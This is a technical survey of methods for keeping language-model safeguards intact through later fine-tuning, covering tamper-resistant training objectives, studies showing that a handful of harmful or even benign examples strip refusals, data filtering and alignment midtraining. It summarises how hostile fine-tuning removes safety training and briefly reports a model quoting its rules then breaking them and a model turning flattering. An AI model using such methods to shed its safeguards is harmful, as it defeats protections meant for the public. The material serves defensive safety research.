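# Optimising models for their behaviour after further fine-tuning

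## What it means to train for behaviour after fine-tuning

Training for behaviour after fine-tuning is a family of machine learning methods that choose a model's weights by how the model will behave after someone trains it further, as well as by how it behaves at release. Interest in these methods comes from the worry that after developers have put much effort into teaching language models to refuse dangerous requests, other people train those models further, some for ordinary business reasons and a few to remove the refusals.

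### Weights, gradient steps and fine-tuning

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers in it, its weights. A large language model has billions of them; θ stands for the whole list. Training also needs a loss, a number that is high when the model does badly on some body of data and low when it does well. Learning, as Huisman, van Rijn and Plaat (2020), in *A Survey of Deep Meta-Learning*, define it, comes down to finding the θ that makes this number small. Nobody can compute the best θ outright for a large network, so training approaches it in small steps. The gradient ∇L(θ) is the list of slopes of the loss, one for each weight, and a gradient step moves the weights a little way downhill:

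$$\theta' = \theta - \alpha \nabla L(\theta),$$

where α is the step size.

Fine-tuning consists of more such steps on new data, starting from a model that somebody has already trained. It may change all the weights or only a small added set. For a language model the data are usually prompts x paired with wanted answers y, and the standard loss, in the notation of Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, is

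$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[-\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big].$$

Here D is the data set, the y_t are the answer's tokens (words or pieces of words), and π_θ is the probability the model assigns to each token given the ones before it. The loss falls as the model assigns higher probability to the desired answers.

This formula has no term for anything else the model does. A customer who fine-tunes on maths problems lowers the loss on those problems, but may also change any other behaviour that depends on the same weights. That includes safeguards, the properties that a developer trains into the weights to limit harm, such as refusing certain requests or lacking certain knowledge.

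### Why a few steps can be enough

A test at release measures a model's behaviour only at a single point, θ. In *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) also tested the points around it. They added random changes of growing size to the weights of four open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download and change) and counted how often each altered model complied with harmful requests. Safety held for small changes and then collapsed almost like a step function, while general ability declined gradually. They call the safe region a "safety basin". The four models scored similarly on a conventional test of 520 harmful prompts, with between 0.19% and 2.5% of the prompts succeeding, but their basins differed in depth and width. Llama 3 did slightly worse than Llama 2 on the conventional test but had the better basin.

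One reason a little fine-tuning can undo safety training is that safety training may change the model rather little. Qi, Panda and colleagues compared models before and after safety training, token by token, using KL divergence, a measure of how far one model's output distribution is from another's. Most of the difference was in the first few tokens of an answer. A Llama 2 model without safety training gave harmful answers to 68.6% of their test requests, but only 2.1% when they forced its answers to begin "I apologize, but I cannot". If a safeguard mostly affects how answers begin, a small change to the weights can remove it. When they fine-tuned the safety-trained version on harmful examples, its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two gradient steps and to 87.9% after six. Models also seem to have a tendency to revert. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) reports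 that fine-tuning a model against its safety training quickly moves it back towards what it learned in pre-training, the long first stage of training on general text.

None of this yet explains why fine-tuning on harmless data should damage safety. In a space of billions of dimensions, a step towards an unrelated task ought to be nearly at right angles to the few directions on which safety depends. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) argues that this holds only at the start of the run. The slope that gradient steps follow changes as the model moves, and curvature in the fine-tuning loss can bend the path into the sensitive directions. Under the paper's conditions, the drift along those directions grows at least with the square of training time, and the damage grows with the square of the drift. The damage therefore grows at least with the fourth power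 of training time, and at that rate doubling the length of a run multiplies it by sixteen. This is a theorem about early training, and it applies only where the curvature couples the new task to the safety directions. In those cases, a developer who sees no harm in the first few steps can infer little about the later ones.

### The objective

If the weights that count are the ones at the end of somebody else's training run, the developer can put that run into the training objective. The form used throughout is

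$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{A\sim\mathcal{A}}\big[L_{\text{out}}(A(\theta))\big] + \lambda\, L_{\text{retain}}(\theta).$$

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) uses this objective with different notation. A is a fine-tuning procedure, and A(θ) denotes the weights it produces from θ. During training, the developer simulates runs of A, each of which is called an inner loop.

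The set 𝒜 contains the fine-tuning procedures that the developer anticipates, with a probability for each. To define it, the developer chooses the data, the number of steps, the update rule, and which weights may change. 𝒜 is always an approximation, because the real set is unknown and long runs take a lot of compute to simulate.

The outer loss, L_out, scores the model after the inner loop. Defining it means choosing what to measure at that point and on which data. L_out can differ from the loss that the fine-tuner minimises.

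The retain loss is computed on the released weights and keeps the model's ordinary abilities intact. Without it, as Tamirisa and colleagues point out, a developer could make a safeguard very hard to remove by overwriting the weights with noise, which would leave the model useless. Their own retain loss combines the usual language-modelling loss on harmless text with a penalty on changes in the model's internal activations on that text. The number λ sets the trade-off between preserving ordinary abilities and getting the desired behaviour after fine-tuning. Because L_retain depends only on θ, a model can score well on it and still have become harder to adapt to legitimate uses. A developer who wants easy adaptation has to add a term for it.

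A model with a single weight shows how the parts interact. Suppose that the property and the ordinary abilities are both best at θ = 0, and each has loss ½θ². The fine-tuner wants θ = 1, and each of their steps covers half the remaining distance. A model released at 0 ends at 0.5 after one step. A developer who minimises only the outer loss after one step would release the model at −1, so that the step lands exactly on 0. But a model at −1 performs poorly at release. Adding a retain loss with weight λ = 0.25 moves the best start to −0.5, and the step then lands on 0.25, so neither loss reaches its minimum.

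If the fine-tuner takes a second step, the model that started at −1 moves to 0.5, where the unprepared model was after one step. The preparation has delayed the fine-tuner by only one step, and after ten steps the two models are practically indistinguishable. In a loss shaped like a simple bowl, moving the start further away can only delay the fine-tuner. Real networks have more complicated losses, and any lasting protection has to come from that complexity. The example also shows that the outer loss ignores the property's value before any fine-tuning. The developer can fix this by including in 𝒜 a procedure that takes no steps, or by adding the property to the retain loss.

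Ordinary practice also has two stages, pre-training and then fine-tuning, but it does not have this objective. Huisman and colleagues use this difference to distinguish meta-learning, the field from which the method comes, from plain transfer of a pre-trained model. In meta-learning the loss explicitly measures performance after adaptation, while in plain transfer it need not. This makes the gradient harder to compute. To lower the outer loss, a developer needs the meta-gradient, which is the gradient of that loss with respect to the weights from which the inner loop starts, and so must work out how changing those weights changes the result of the training run.

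### Three aims that share the form

The objective first served to make later learning fast. Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, wanted starting weights from which a network could pick up a new task from a handful of examples. Their method, MAML, samples a task i, takes one or a few gradient steps on a few of its examples, and measures the same task's loss on fresh examples. With one step the objective is

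$$\min_\theta \sum_i L_i\big(\theta - \alpha\nabla L_i(\theta)\big).$$

Here the inner loop and the outer loss work toward the same goal, because the developer wants the fine-tuner to succeed. In the paper's words, the method trains the model "to be easy to fine-tune". There is no retain loss, since nobody intends to use the starting weights without fine-tuning them.

Benign fine-tuning has a legitimate purpose and is not intended to change safety behaviour. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) reported that common, harmless data sets can still weaken safety training, though less than harmful ones do. Keeping a property through benign fine-tuning requires two different losses. The inner loop minimises the user's loss, for instance on customer-service dialogues, and the outer loss measures the property afterwards. For refusals, the outer loss could be the loss on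 refusals of harmful requests, or the KL divergence between the original and fine-tuned models' answers to those requests, which is how Springer and colleagues measure damage. The user does not mind whether the property survives, so weights that satisfy both user and developer may well exist. The developer's task is to find a starting point from which ordinary training reaches them.

Hostile fine-tuning is fine-tuning intended to remove a safeguard or to restore a removed capability, and here the two parties want opposite things. Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Destructing Models*, which appeared at a conference in 2023, inverted the MAML construction to obstruct harmful uses. If L_harm is the loss that the hostile fine-tuner tries to lower, their outer loss is in essence

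$$L_{\text{out}}(A(\theta)) = -L_{\text{harm}}(A(\theta)).$$

The inner loop lowers L_harm, and the developer changes θ so that L_harm stays high anyway. Meta-learning usually looks for a starting point close to the optimum for many tasks, while Tamirisa and colleagues describe looking for one far from the adversary's optimum. The one-weight example shows why distance alone is a weak defence. Henderson and colleagues hope for a better one, which starts the model in a region where gradient descent still finds a good solution to the desired task but gets stuck in a poor one for the harmful task.

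Flipping the sign of the adversary's loss is only one option. To keep knowledge out of a model, Tamirisa and colleagues rewarded the model for high-entropy predictions after the inner loop. For refusals, they used a loss that favours refusing answers over compliant ones. That loss would work equally well against benign fine-tuning. The two aims then differ in 𝒜, which covers what the simulated fine-tuner trains on and how hard they try.

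### Who does the fine-tuning

Developers often fine-tune their own models. They control the data, can test the result, and can start again if the model has lost a property they wanted to keep.

Customers may also fine-tune a model through an interface, without holding the weights. Google Cloud offers this for its Gemini models. The customer supplies labelled examples, and the service adjusts the weights. OpenAI is leaving this business. Its *Deprecations* page records that organisations new to fine-tuning lost access on 7 May 2026, that further restrictions followed on 2 July, and that existing customers cannot start new jobs from 6 January 2027. A company that runs such an interface can inspect the training data, test the resulting model and withdraw it, although a determined customer may disguise the data's purpose.

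With open weights, the developer has none of these controls. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two OpenAI releases. When an update in April 2025 made GPT-4o excessively flattering, the company went back to the previous version. It could not do the same with the open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading over three million times a month, because no one can recall the copies. Users can also switch off any filter that sits outside the model. The only protections left are those the developer has built into the weights, so most research on resisting hostile fine-tuning concerns open-weight models. Some models are available both ways. For example, people can download Thinking Machines' Inkling in full or fine-tune it on the company's own service (Axios, *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI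 model*, 2026).

### Average cases and worst cases

What counts as success also depends on who does the fine-tuning. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) separates an average-case problem, whether an ordinary user will remove a safeguard by accident, from a worst-case one, whether any adversary can remove it on purpose. The distinction comes from older fields such as nuclear engineering, where safety deals with accidents and security with attackers. One can estimate how often accidents happen, but attackers look for the rare failure and exploit it repeatedly. In an example from *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024), a fault that would occur by accident once in a million tries may work for an attacker on every try.

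If a property survives 100 benign fine-tuning runs drawn at random from those that customers carry out, the developer can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 3% of such runs destroy it. The same 100 runs provide almost no evidence of resistance to a hostile fine-tuner, who does not choose runs at random and can refute the claim with one success. Evidence for resistance has to come from people who try hard to break the safeguard, change their approach when an attempt fails, and report their best result instead of their average. A method that fails that test can still be worth using to protect against accidental damage.

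The objective takes an expectation over 𝒜, which suits benign fine-tuning well enough if 𝒜 resembles what users do. A hostile fine-tuner would try many procedures and keep the one that works best, so the matching objective would replace the expectation with a maximum over everything they might try. No developer can compute that maximum. Tamirisa and colleagues instead average over attacks sampled from a set, so a low training loss is weak evidence that the model will withstand an attack outside the set.

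Claims of resistance should also specify the attacker's resources. Casper and colleagues argue that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so the practical goal is to make undoing them laborious enough. Qi, Wei and colleagues compare this to safe ratings, where a TL-15 label certifies that a safe withstands an expert with a limited set of common tools for fifteen minutes. Tamirisa and colleagues likewise assume an attacker with a reasonable compute budget, such as a run of 500 steps. They exclude anyone able to spend a significant fraction of what pre-training cost, because such an attacker could train a model without safeguards from scratch.

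## How much safety survives fine-tuning without special training

Simulating fine-tuning during training takes a lot of compute, so a developer should do it only if it preserves more of a safeguard than less compute-intensive measures do. The baseline for that comparison is how much of the safeguard an ordinary model loses when fine-tuned. This loss varies widely with the data and the type of safeguard, and it depends partly on how carefully someone runs the fine-tuning.

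### The 2023 finding

In 2023 OpenAI opened GPT-3.5 Turbo to fine-tuning by customers, and Meta's guide to Llama 2 suggested fine-tuning it for particular products. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, a team from Princeton, Virginia Tech, IBM and Stanford tested how fine-tuning affected refusals. They fine-tuned all seven billion weights of Llama-2-7b-Chat using Meta's own recipe, and GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's interface, where they could change only the number of passes over the data. They then gave each model 330 harmful instructions, thirty for each of eleven kinds of use that the companies' policies prohibit. GPT-4 read every answer alongside the policy and scored its harmfulness from 1 to 5.

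Fine-tuning on 10 to 100 openly harmful examples removed most of the refusals in both models, including refusals of requests unlike those in the examples. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, ten examples were enough, and the fine-tuning cost under 20 cents. Ten examples with nothing explicitly harmful in them had much the same effect, so a company can't rely on screening its customers' data. Alpaca and Dolly, two harmless public collections of everyday instructions with answers, did milder damage, as did a similar collection about images. The team suggested that the model might be forgetting its safety training as it learns something new, or that training it to be more helpful might conflict with training it to be harmless.

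The result for harmful data has held up in later work. When Springer and colleagues fine-tuned two newer small models on harmful data, the average harmfulness of the models' answers rose from below 1.3 to between 4.0 and 4.9 out of 5. The result for harmless data has needed more revision.

### How much of the loss comes from poor settings

Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, first repeated the benign experiment with the 2023 settings. After ordinary fine-tuning on Dolly, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave unsafe answers to 83 of 520 harmful prompts (15.96%). They then tried smaller steps, more examples per step, and more passes over the data to make up for slower learning. The best combination reduced the number of unsafe answers to 24 (4.62%). On Alpaca, the rate fell from 18.46% to 8.08%.

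Kim and colleagues checked whether the gentler settings preserve safety by teaching the model less. They used MT-Bench, a test in which another model rates answers out of 10. The gentler settings didn't consistently reduce usefulness. The Dolly model's score rose from 4.46 to 4.89, while the Alpaca model's fell from 4.98 to 4.67. Some data barely reduced safety even under the old settings. After fine-tuning on samples from ORCA, another set of instructions, the model gave an unsafe answer to at most one of the 520 prompts.

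They also tested a running average of the weights, which they update at each step t:

$$\bar\theta_t = \eta\,\bar\theta_{t-1} + (1-\eta)\,\theta_t.$$

The averaged model gave unsafe answers to 2.70% of prompts after Dolly and 3.08% after Alpaca. Kim and colleagues attribute these results to averaging, which they say retains knowledge from the original weights. But with the formula as printed and their preferred η of 0.25, the original weights' direct share falls below one part in a million after ten steps, so this explanation is at best incomplete. The result is worth reproducing before relying on the method.

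The scoring also calls for some care because the percentages come from keyword matching. An answer counts as safe if it contains any phrase from a list that includes "illegal" and "Hello!", so an answer that complies with a request but mentions that it is illegal would pass. Scores from a model used as a judge moved in the same direction, with average harmfulness after fine-tuning on Dolly falling from 1.59 to 1.34 on the five-point scale.

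Results on other models were less reassuring. Better settings reduced the unsafe rate after fine-tuning on Dolly from 63.46% to 13.27% for Qwen2.5-3B and from 49.04% to 18.27% for Phi-3. On WildJailbreak, a set of disguised harmful requests, the rates remained between 49% and 67% for all three models. The comparison starts from models that had already been fine-tuned, so some of that weakness may have been present at release. Even so, a developer who tests only plain requests would greatly overestimate a model's safety.

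Whoever runs the fine-tuning chooses the settings. A developer that fine-tunes its own model, or does so for customers, can adopt better settings immediately. The developer of an open-weight model can only recommend them to others, and a hostile fine-tuner will ignore the recommendation.

### Why harmless data can still do damage

Springer and colleagues argue that the problem lies deeper than settings. They treat a safeguard as a skill with a set of ideal answers, and measure its loss by how much less probability the model assigns to those answers. They assume that the released model, θ*, gives exactly the ideal answers with the right probabilities. Fine-tuning can then only make the skill worse, and for a small change Δθ in the weights the loss is approximately

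$$\Delta u \approx \tfrac12\,\Delta\theta^{\top} F\,\Delta\theta.$$

F is the Fisher information matrix, which describes how sharply the model's answers change as the weights move in each direction. If a step of length s went in a random direction among n weights, the expected loss would be s² Tr(F)/2n, where Tr(F) adds up the sharpness over all directions. With billions of weights and only a few sharp directions, this is tiny. Real fine-tuning does more damage under three conditions:

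1. A small group of directions, M, contains nearly all the sharpness in F.
2. At the start, the gradient g of the fine-tuning loss has almost no component in M. Its size there is at most ε.
3. The Hessian H of the fine-tuning loss, the matrix of second derivatives that describes its curvature, turns the gradient towards M. The component of Hg in M, weighted by the sharpness there, is at least γ.

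If training follows the gradient smoothly for a time t, the weights move by

$$\theta(t)-\theta^* = -t\,g + \tfrac{t^2}{2}\,Hg + O(t^3).$$

The first term lies almost entirely outside M, but the second has a component in M, and putting that into the quadratic formula gives the fourth-power law already described. The paper's lower bound on the weighted drift is (γ/2)t² − εt, minus third-order terms, so it is uninformative until t exceeds 2ε/γ, and it fails again once the third-order terms matter. If the gradient points into M from the start, the loss grows as t², which is faster than t⁴ early on. The fourth-power law therefore applies to tasks whose gradient initially lies almost entirely outside M, which are the ones that look safest at first.

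The paper's main experiments test parts of this argument. In Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B, a few directions accounted for most of the measured sharpness. Springer and colleagues also computed an overlap score by putting the actual change in the weights into the quadratic formula. When they fine-tuned all the weights, the more damaging data sets generally had higher scores, with one exception. The pattern was unclear with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. They present the score as a way to assess risk in advance, but it can only be computed after fine-tuning because it uses the weight change. They didn't measure γ, because the calculation required too much computation, and they didn't test the fourth-power rate.

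Their own results are also evidence against the stronger claim that damage is unavoidable. Fine-tuning all the weights on a hundred maths problems raised Qwen's harmfulness score from 1.24 to 3.42, but Llama's only from 1.11 to 1.38. With LoRA, Llama's score stayed at 1.10.

In this theory, t is the step size multiplied by the number of steps, so taking half-size steps for twice as long should do the same damage. Kim and colleagues, however, found less damage with smaller steps even when they trained for longer. The theory describes a perfectly smooth descent and leaves out the noise and overshooting of large steps. Better settings, such as smaller steps, may remove the damage from noise and overshooting but not the damage from curvature.

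### Where refusals break inside the model

*When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a second explanation for why fine-tuning weakens safety. In this account, a model learns to represent harmful content during pre-training, and safety training mostly teaches its last layers to route those representations to a refusal. Benign fine-tuning would then disturb the routing but leave the representations in place.

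They gave Llama 3.1 8B extra safety training, fine-tuned it on 100 Alpaca examples, and measured the sharpness of each block of weights, as Springer and colleagues had done for whole modules. In part of the final layer, sharpness for refusals rose 11.2-fold, compared with only 1.2-fold for answering science questions in a model that had learned that skill. They also decoded the model's internal state after every layer, as if that layer were the last, to see whether it favoured refusing or complying. After fine-tuning, the refusal signal still grew through the later layers, but the compliance signal grew earlier and ended up stronger.

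To test for a cause, they copied the internal state at one layer, at the point where the answer begins, from the safe model into the fine-tuned model. For each layer ℓ they computed

$$\text{Effect}(\ell)=\frac{m^{(\ell)}-m^{\text{fine-tuned}}}{m^{\text{safe}}-m^{\text{fine-tuned}}},$$

where m is the lead of refusal over compliance and m with the superscript (ℓ) is that lead after the copy. An effect of 1 means that the copy restores the whole difference. At the final layer the effect was 96.9%.

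That figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Only a rescaling and the final read-out come after the last layer, so copying its state nearly copies the first word of the answer. Copying the state at earlier layers had less effect, which is more informative. The fine-tuned model's later layers could still produce compliance from the safe model's state, as the routing account predicts.

Refusals also came back easily. Ten safety examples brought the unsafe rate back to zero after fine-tuning on 100 benign examples, and fifty did so after fine-tuning on 5,000. Making one model begin its answers with an apology cut its unsafe rate from 59.6% to 2.1%. Guo and colleagues conclude that the relevant representations survive fine-tuning. But Qi, Panda and colleagues saw the same effect in a Llama 2 model that had never had safety training, so the representations may not come from that training. If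 so, safety training makes only a shallow change to behaviour that is easy to lose and easy to restore.

The table shows how fine-tuning on Alpaca affected the standard versions of two models. MMLU is a broad multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores 25%.

| Model and method | Unsafe answers before | After 100 examples | After 5,000 | MMLU before | After 100 | After 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
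| Llama 3.1 8B, all weights | 6.2% | 75.4% | 71.2% | 68.6% | 55.0% | 28.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, LoRA | 6.2% | 2.4% | 44.8% | 68.6% | 68.2% | 65.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, all weights | 7.3% | 63.6% | 57.9% | 74.3% | 69.7% | 50.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, LoRA | 7.3% | 4.5% | 9.1% | 74.3% | 74.2% | 71.7% |

The rows for full fine-tuning don't refute Kim and colleagues, because the learning rate was one they identify as high. Llama's exam score also fell almost to chance, so anyone who checked that model would have thrown it away. The LoRA rows are harder to attribute to careless fine-tuning. Llama kept nearly all of its general ability through 5,000 examples, yet its unsafe rate rose to 44.8%, while Qwen's unsafe rate barely changed. Gentle fine-tuning preserves refusals well over short runs, but over longer runs the outcome depends on the model.

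Choosing the data carefully helped less. Guo and colleagues used two published selection methods to pick the 100 Alpaca examples whose gradients conflicted least with safety, but the unsafe rate still exceeded 52% in every case.

### Knowledge the model never learned

Models learn to refuse late in training. Developers might do better by intervening earlier, and the best evidence for this comes from models that never acquire certain knowledge.

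In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without text relevant to biological weapons. They flagged every document that contained at least two technical terms from a list they had drawn up. Their strong filter removed all flagged documents, or 8.42% of the main training text and 9.36% of a smaller, higher-quality set used in the last stage. Their weak filter treated the main text the same way, but in the last stage it used a small classifier to keep flagged documents that were harmless, and so removed 4.96% of that set. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used in training, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

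They measured the missing knowledge with the biology part of WMDP, a multiple-choice test of proxy knowledge for biological, chemical and cyber weapons. Random guessing scores 25%, but always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the biology questions. They therefore kept only the 868 questions that other models couldn't answer from the options alone, and added a version of the test in which the model never sees the options together.

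The filtered models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant biology text, more than ten times what earlier safeguards added after pre-training had withstood. Circuit breaking, which trains a finished model to scramble its internal processing of harmful text, did slightly better than filtering on the multiple-choice questions before any further fine-tuning. But when the researchers fine-tuned both kinds of model on ordinary Wikipedia text, circuit breaking rapidly stopped working, while the filtered models' scores didn't change. Fine-tuning on unrelated text can apparently uncover facts that a model has only learned to suppress, though it can't teach the model facts it never learned.

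Filtered models still did well on the biology questions when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. Circuit breaking stopped them from using the passage, so the two methods complement each other, but no combination held up when a model was both fine-tuned and given such a passage. The researchers also tried adding deliberately false biology to the training text and found no compelling evidence that it improved on filtering alone.

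O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps doesn't take much computing. They think the attacker's main difficulty would be getting good data, and note that building the WMDP data sets and tests cost more than $200,000. Their models were also weak by current standards and had no instruction training. The result is strong evidence for the principle, but it doesn't show how much fine-tuning a frontier model would withstand.

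### Dispositions trained in early

Filtering training data seems to work less well for dispositions than for knowledge. A disposition is a behavioural tendency, such as refusing or being honest, that need not depend on any particular fact. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another group had trained on text filtered for toxic content. These models didn't consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge that comes from a small subset of documents, whereas a model can pick up a general tendency almost anywhere.

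Adding text may work better. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained models of the same size on text that included about 1% synthetic documents in which AI systems face high-stakes choices and behave well. They then asked the models to choose between a good and a bad action in thousands of short scenarios. Models trained without the documents chose the bad action 45% of the time, while those trained with them did so 9% of the time. On scenarios for which they had written no documents, the rate fell from 40% to 6%. Filtering out text about AI instead of adding documents lowered the 45% rate only to 31%.

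The effect survived post-training, the stages that turn a raw model into an assistant. Tice and colleagues trained all their models on about 4 billion tokens of example conversations, then on about 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. When told to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with the added documents chose the bad action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary one. Further fine-tuning on 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python code generally left these rates unchanged.

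This last test is encouraging but not very severe. The models without the special documents also kept their rates, so the test can't show that early training protects a disposition better than late training. The models had also seen some of the questions before. The team had expected some drift back towards pre-training behaviour, based on *Language Models Resist Alignment*, but found none.

Developers may not need to start from scratch. Midtraining is a stage between pre-training and post-training in which a developer continues pre-training on a smaller, selected body of text. In alignment midtraining, that text includes documents about how a model should behave. When Tice and colleagues added their documents only in a further stage covering the last 1% of the base model's training, the rate after post-training was 15.2%, compared with 13.2% when they included the documents throughout.

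In *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) looked for what breaks the effect. They invented a world where a model assigns crews to trading ships, either by a charter of fair rules or by the lowest price. They midtrained models of up to 110 billion weights on documents favouring one method or the other, then fine-tuned them on 8,192 example assignments. They tested the models on assignments where the two methods would select different crews.

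The content of those 8,192 examples mattered most. When the charter and the price favoured the same crew in every example, the largest model followed the charter in 90% of tests after charter midtraining. When 164 examples (2%) favoured the cheapest crew against the charter, the figure dropped to 13%. The drop occurred across model sizes and amounts of midtraining. In conversation, however, the two versions endorsed the charter about equally often.

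This result can be read as the model learning a consistent rule from the fine-tuning data, rather than as 2% of the data overriding all its earlier training. Choosing the cheapest crew fits all 8,192 examples, while following the charter fits only 98% of them. Either way, midtraining can determine what a model does where later data leave the choice open, but in these experiments it gave little protection once the fine-tuning data conflicted with it.

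The type of post-training also mattered. In a separate experiment with a 26-billion-weight model, charter midtraining gave a 34-point lead over a control after fine-tuning on examples. After reinforcement learning, in which the model tries answers and receives rewards, the lead was 8 points when the model answered without reasoning first. When it reasoned first, it sometimes quoted the charter and then chose the cheapest crew anyway.

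Midtraining also did not reliably carry over to rules that the later examples left out. Compliance with two such rules rose from 19% to 53% in the largest model, but only from 26% to 37% in a 27-billion-parameter model. The gains shrank when Baines and colleagues replaced worked examples of those rules in the midtraining documents with descriptions. Most of their results come from a single training run per condition in an artificial setting, so the exact numbers are less reliable than the pattern.

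Fine-tuning on unrelated data can erase the effect of a small intervention. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 3,000 documents that link AI systems with compassion for animals. The model scored 77% on their test of compassionate reasoning, compared with 40% when trained on questions and answers instead. This advantage disappeared after 5,000 samples of unrelated instruction training. The amount of midtraining may explain part of the contrast with Tice and colleagues, who used about 500 million tokens of synthetic text even in their shortest version, roughly a hundred times as much. Baines and colleagues also cite conflicting results from an Anthropic study, in which the effects of such documents persisted through reinforcement learning, and an OpenAI study, in which they tended to disappear during training on reasoning.

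### Why the two kinds of safeguard last differently

Reversing a disposition only requires making the model favour something it can already do, whereas restoring missing knowledge requires supplying that knowledge. This would explain why ten examples could undo refusals in 2023, while hundreds of millions of tokens left the filtered models substantially resistant. The experiments used different models and tests, so the size of the gap means little, but we would expect a gap in this direction.

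The difference between missing knowledge and dispositions is even clearer with benign fine-tuning. Customer service data contain no virology, so training on them can't restore missing virology, but it may well change how likely the model is to refuse. The failure of circuit breaking after fine-tuning on Wikipedia text suggests that benign data can also bring back suppressed knowledge. A developer who says that a model "lacks" some knowledge should therefore say whether the model never learned it or only learned not to show it.

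Filtering a document out of the training data doesn't stop someone from putting it in the prompt. A model trained to refuse can still refuse in that case. Filtering alone is therefore not enough for a capability that would be dangerous if the model were given the document.

### What to measure first

Before using a special training method, a developer should fine-tune the ordinary model in the ways that customers are likely to, once with common default settings and once with well-chosen ones. The first run shows how much safety the model will lose when users are careless. The second shows what the special method has to beat if the developer controls the fine-tuning. The developer should choose the settings on one set of harmful prompts and report results on another, because otherwise the baseline will look safer than it is.

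The comparison should also include simple remedies. When Kim and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on Dolly, 15.96% of answers were unsafe with ordinary fine-tuning, 3.72% with LoRA and 4.81% with safety examples mixed into the data. Another method adjusts each training step so that it doesn't raise the loss on stored safety examples. It reduced unsafe answers to 0.58%, but the usefulness score fell from 4.46 to 3.81. A developer who can retrain the model afterwards should also try the repair that worked for Guo and colleagues, which was to train on a few dozen safety examples at the end. If that restores refusals, the developer would gain little from a more elaborate method, though it may still help customers who would never do the repair.

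Each run needs at least two other measurements: how well the model learned the new task and how much general ability it kept. Otherwise, a method can look safe because it blocks learning, or general damage to the model can be mistaken for evidence that safety is fragile. The developer should also test at several points during the run and keep training for as long as real customers do, since the safety of Llama with LoRA looked fine after 100 examples but poor after 5,000.

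Small differences may be due to chance. In the work on settings, the gap between 4.62% and 2.70% is the difference between 24 and 14 prompts out of 520. Chance in the choice of prompts alone could move the count of 24 by about nine in either direction, and results will also vary between training runs. Several runs on several data sets are more useful than reporting a second decimal place. The prompts should include disguised requests, and someone should read a sample of the answers to check the automatic scoring.

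To test knowledge, the developer should compare the model with one that had the same training without the filter, both with and without the relevant text in the prompt. To test a disposition, the developer should watch what the model does when acting on the disposition has a downside, because Baines and colleagues learned almost nothing from asking about its values. Adding a small share of contrary examples to otherwise harmless data is also worthwhile, because real data sets probably contain some and 2% was enough to change the result.

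## Computing the exact gradient through the fine-tuning steps

If every step of a fine-tuning run is a smooth function of the weights, the chain rule gives the exact meta-gradient. For a large model, this calculation is difficult because it takes a lot of memory and time, and the result is sometimes infinite.

### From one step to many

Let φ₀ = θ be the weights at the start of the inner loop, φ_k the weights after k steps, and η the inner loop's step size, which earlier formulas called α. If L_in is the loss that the fine-tuner minimises, one step gives

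$$\phi_1 = \theta - \eta\nabla L_{\text{in}}(\theta).$$

Suppose the developer shifts θ by a small amount δ. The end point would shift by δ as well, except that the gradient step also changes, because the slope at the new start is slightly different. The Hessian H of L_in gives that difference in slope as Hδ. The end point therefore moves by δ − ηHδ, or (I − ηH)δ, where I is the identity matrix. By the chain rule, the meta-gradient is

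$$\nabla_\theta L_{\text{out}}(\phi_1) = (I-\eta H)\,\nabla L_{\text{out}}(\phi_1).$$

The gradient on the right is the ordinary gradient of the outer loss at the fine-tuned parameters. Multiplying it by (I − ηH) gives the gradient with respect to the initial parameters.

Each further step adds a factor of the same kind. After K steps,

$$\nabla_\theta L_{\text{out}}(\phi_K) = (I-\eta H_0)(I-\eta H_1)\cdots(I-\eta H_{K-1})\,\nabla L_{\text{out}}(\phi_K),$$

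where H_k is the Hessian of the fine-tuning loss at φ_k, on the data for that step. Software evaluates this from right to left. It starts with v = ∇L_out(φ_K) and goes back through the run, replacing v with v − ηH_k v at each step. When it reaches the start, v is the meta-gradient. The developer averages this over the simulated runs and adds λ∇L_retain(θ), which is an ordinary gradient because the retain loss depends directly on the released weights.

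A rough expansion shows which starting weights the objective favours. For one small step,

$$L_{\text{out}}(\phi_1) \approx L_{\text{out}}(\theta) - \eta\,\nabla L_{\text{in}}(\theta)\cdot\nabla L_{\text{out}}(\theta).$$

The developer can lower this by lowering the outer loss at release, or by finding weights where the two gradients point in similar directions, so that a step that lowers the fine-tuner's loss also lowers the developer's. For a safeguard and a well-meaning customer, that means finding weights from which the customer's training no longer weakens the safeguard.

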